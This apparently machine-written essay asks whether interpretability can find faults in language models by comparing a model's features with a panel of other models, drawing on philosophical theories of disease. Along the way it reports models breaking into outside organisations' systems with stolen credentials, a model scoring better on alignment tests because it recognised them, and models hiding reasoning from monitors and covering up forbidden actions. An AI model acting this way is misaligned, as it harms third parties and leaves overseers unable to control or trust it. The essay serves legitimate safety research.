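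Boorse's theory also needs a goal for the parts to contribute to. Boorse admits that even for animals, the goal depends partly on biologists' interests, since a geneticist and an ecologist may pick different ones. He takes the goals of survival and reproduction from physiology textbooks, but there are no similarly settled goals for a language model.

Pretraining rewards the prediction of text. By that standard, a part that imitates a liar convincingly is working well. Later training often rewards high scores from a grader, so a part that exploits the grader's mistakes also counts as healthy. For a model, the closest match to survival and reproduction is probably staying in use and becoming the starting point for the next version. A part that recognises tests and makes the model behave during them would help greatly with both.

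Most people would call all of these parts faults, or at least worrying, which suggests they are judging the parts by what developers and users want from the model. That standard is reasonable, but somebody has to state what developers and users want. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to guess about unfamiliar people, and Qwen3-1.7B apparently guesses. Which of them has the fault depends on whether its users would rather it guess or decline, and studying a larger sample of models wouldn't settle that.

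### Common faults and harmless oddities

Boorse's account has trouble with diseases that nearly everyone has. It can handle tooth decay, because any particular spot on a tooth is usually sound even if most people have some decay. Lung irritation from polluted air is harder, since it affects the whole organ in the whole population. Boorse suggests counting all damage from the environment as disease, however common it is. This is sensible, but it requires knowing the cause of the condition, which can't be learned from frequency alone.

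An atlas of features has the same weakness, which Wu and Che list among their method's limitations. Any mechanism that all the panel members share is counted as normal, so it never appears in the remainder that examiners search.

Recent events may provide an example. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's model used stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Google's model guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in two others. If a panel included one model from each of these companies, every model in it would come from a developer that had such an incident.

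The incidents don't show how often models overstep, or whether the four share an internal mechanism. Anthropic found three affected organisations after reviewing 141,000 test runs, so the behaviour seems to have been rare even in tests of this kind. Badly sealed test environments also contributed, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given its model internet access. Still, the actions were faults because of what they did to other people's computers, and nobody needed a panel to recognise that. Liver disease could likewise be detected without the enzyme range that had hidden it.

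An unusual neuron may also be harmless. Cammarata, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, describes one that tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. Most panels might contain nothing like it, yet its presence seems harmless.

Many philosophers therefore require harm as well as abnormality before they call something a disease. Others, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* calls constructivists, think people first identify a condition they dislike, then look for the bodily process that causes it and call that process abnormal. Interpretability researchers often work this way. OpenAI's team knew that its models were giving malicious advice before it looked for the features responsible. This method works well for explaining known misbehaviour, but it doesn't help with faults that haven't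 yet caused any.

### Five models may count as one

Reference ranges assume a population of more or less separate individuals. Language models learn from much the same web pages, and some learn from one another. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that actors linked to Alibaba had used 151 million interactions with Claude to copy its abilities into Alibaba's Qwen models. If the allegation is true, a panel of models that includes both Claude and a recent Qwen has fewer independent members than it seems to.

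A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that researchers take the same measurement in n models, that it varies equally in each, and that any two models have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

where σ² is the variance for a single model. An average over m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the panel is worth:

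$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For five models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The correlations below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Correlation between models | Worth of 5 models | Worth of 39 models | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 39 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps once the correlation between them is high. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand models would provide only about as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

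The formula concerns only how well a panel represents models in general. The panel is still a fair comparison for a new model trained on the same web pages and the same outputs from other models. Problems arise when the new model doesn't share those sources, or when someone argues that a trait must be harmless because all five models have it. The correlation may also differ between measurements, since a model that copies another's answers may not compute them in the same way.

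Models also change much faster than bodies do. Boorse points out that medicine depends on biological designs staying constant. A doctor who suspects pancreatitis can be confident that the patient has a pancreas and that it is near the stomach. In Cammarata's example from neural networks, almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. A reference range from the older design would have made the improved network look like an extreme outlier, although most people would prefer it.

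The leading commercial models are largely missing from any public panel, because measuring activations requires access that their developers don't give to outsiders. This may be starting to change. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with company laptops and roughly the same permissions as its internal risk teams. Qubit reports that they may publish their findings without the company's editorial control, apart from redactions for security, legal or commercial reasons. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then announced a similar commitment. But evaluators inside one company would see many versions of one family of models. Establishing a normal range across developers would require the companies to run the same measurements and share the results, and they might well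 redact details of a model's internals for commercial reasons.

### Reading a model like a program

All these difficulties come from judging a model by comparing it with others. A programmer reviewing code can tell that a line that deletes the customer database is a bug without checking other programs, because the programmer knows what the line does and what the program is for. If researchers could read a model's mechanisms in the same way, they might not need a population of models to compare against.

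A researcher can judge whether some mechanisms are healthy with almost no baseline. For example, anyone who wants a model to admit when it doesn't know something can see that the circuit behind Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's paper failed, whether or not other models have the same circuit.

Reading individual neurons can also dispel a false alarm. Cammarata now argues that InceptionV1's well-known neuron for both cats and cars detects a V-shaped contour. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. A language neuron seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text, until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Comparing these neurons with those in other models would have shown whether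 they were common, but not what they did.

The approach fails because most of a large model has not yet been interpreted. Amodei estimated in 2025 that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic had found just over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be about 3% of a billion. It had traced only a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. Researchers can therefore report faults in the parts they have interpreted, but they can't conclude that the rest of the model is sound.

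The parts of a network that researchers haven't interpreted can also undermine conclusions about the parts they have. A commenter on *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, an essay in favour of aiming at full understanding, argues that answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns the answer. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, so even an experiment on the right mechanism can give a misleading result.

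Cammarata's audits offer some hope of closing the gap, since they left only 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B unexplained. Cammarata suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part, because each explanation limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. But that still leaves 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles per million neurons, and knowing what makes a neuron respond is much less than knowing what thousands of them do together. Cammarata also expects "deception" to break up into finer parts that matter for safety.

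Until researchers can interpret nearly everything in a model, comparing it with other models helps them decide what to examine first. An unexplained feature found in no other model isn't necessarily bad, but it is a more promising place to start than one of the millions that all models appear to share. The limits described above apply here too, because researchers would examine a fault shared by all the models last.

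### One imperfect test among several

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that researchers will ever read a model that completely. Many people favour interpretability because a deceptive model could give perfect answers in every behavioural test. Nanda used to find this argument convincing, but now objects that interpretability can't rule out deception either, because its tools also have errors and failing to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called instead for a portfolio of methods, including probes, which Nanda described as boring but effective.

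A portfolio of methods helps only to the extent that the methods make different mistakes. Suppose behavioural tests miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and a probe misses it 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, both miss it only 6% of the time. If the probe misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, adding it achieves nothing. A portfolio reduces the need for a population of healthy models because no single method has to certify that a model is normal, but researchers still need controls, in the form of examples of known good and bad behaviour, to estimate these error rates.

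*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, gives an example of how partial understanding can be useful. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

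The experiment didn't require knowing how common test awareness is among language models. But it did involve a rough baseline, because a score of zero looked suspicious only to people who expected a higher one. It also needed controls to rule out side effects of the steering itself.

Nanda's team has dropped near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal, but still considers it one reasonable bet among several. In October 2026, Nanda called the work in Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and objected that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

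Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only its text may miss more. The team also investigates particular incidents, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators can often find out why a model did something by changing the circumstances and watching what happens inside the same model. The check-up that Amodei hoped for would have to detect whether anything at all is wrong, which is much harder without either a complete reading of the model or a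 normal range.

Some researchers still aim to understand networks completely. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A real debugger often reveals mistaken assumptions that nobody had thought to check. The essay also argues that a fix nobody understands may fail without warning when models change, which is a fair objection to relying on steering just because it works today.

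The essay's evidence of progress comes from small networks. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. By training new models to use few connections, the essay's author and colleagues can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the new models were designed to be legible. It also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding yet devised. It proposes a fully interpretable GPT-1 as the next target, although that model is many generations behind those now in use. The hope is that motifs found there would recur in larger models and give examiners some idea of what to expect inside them.
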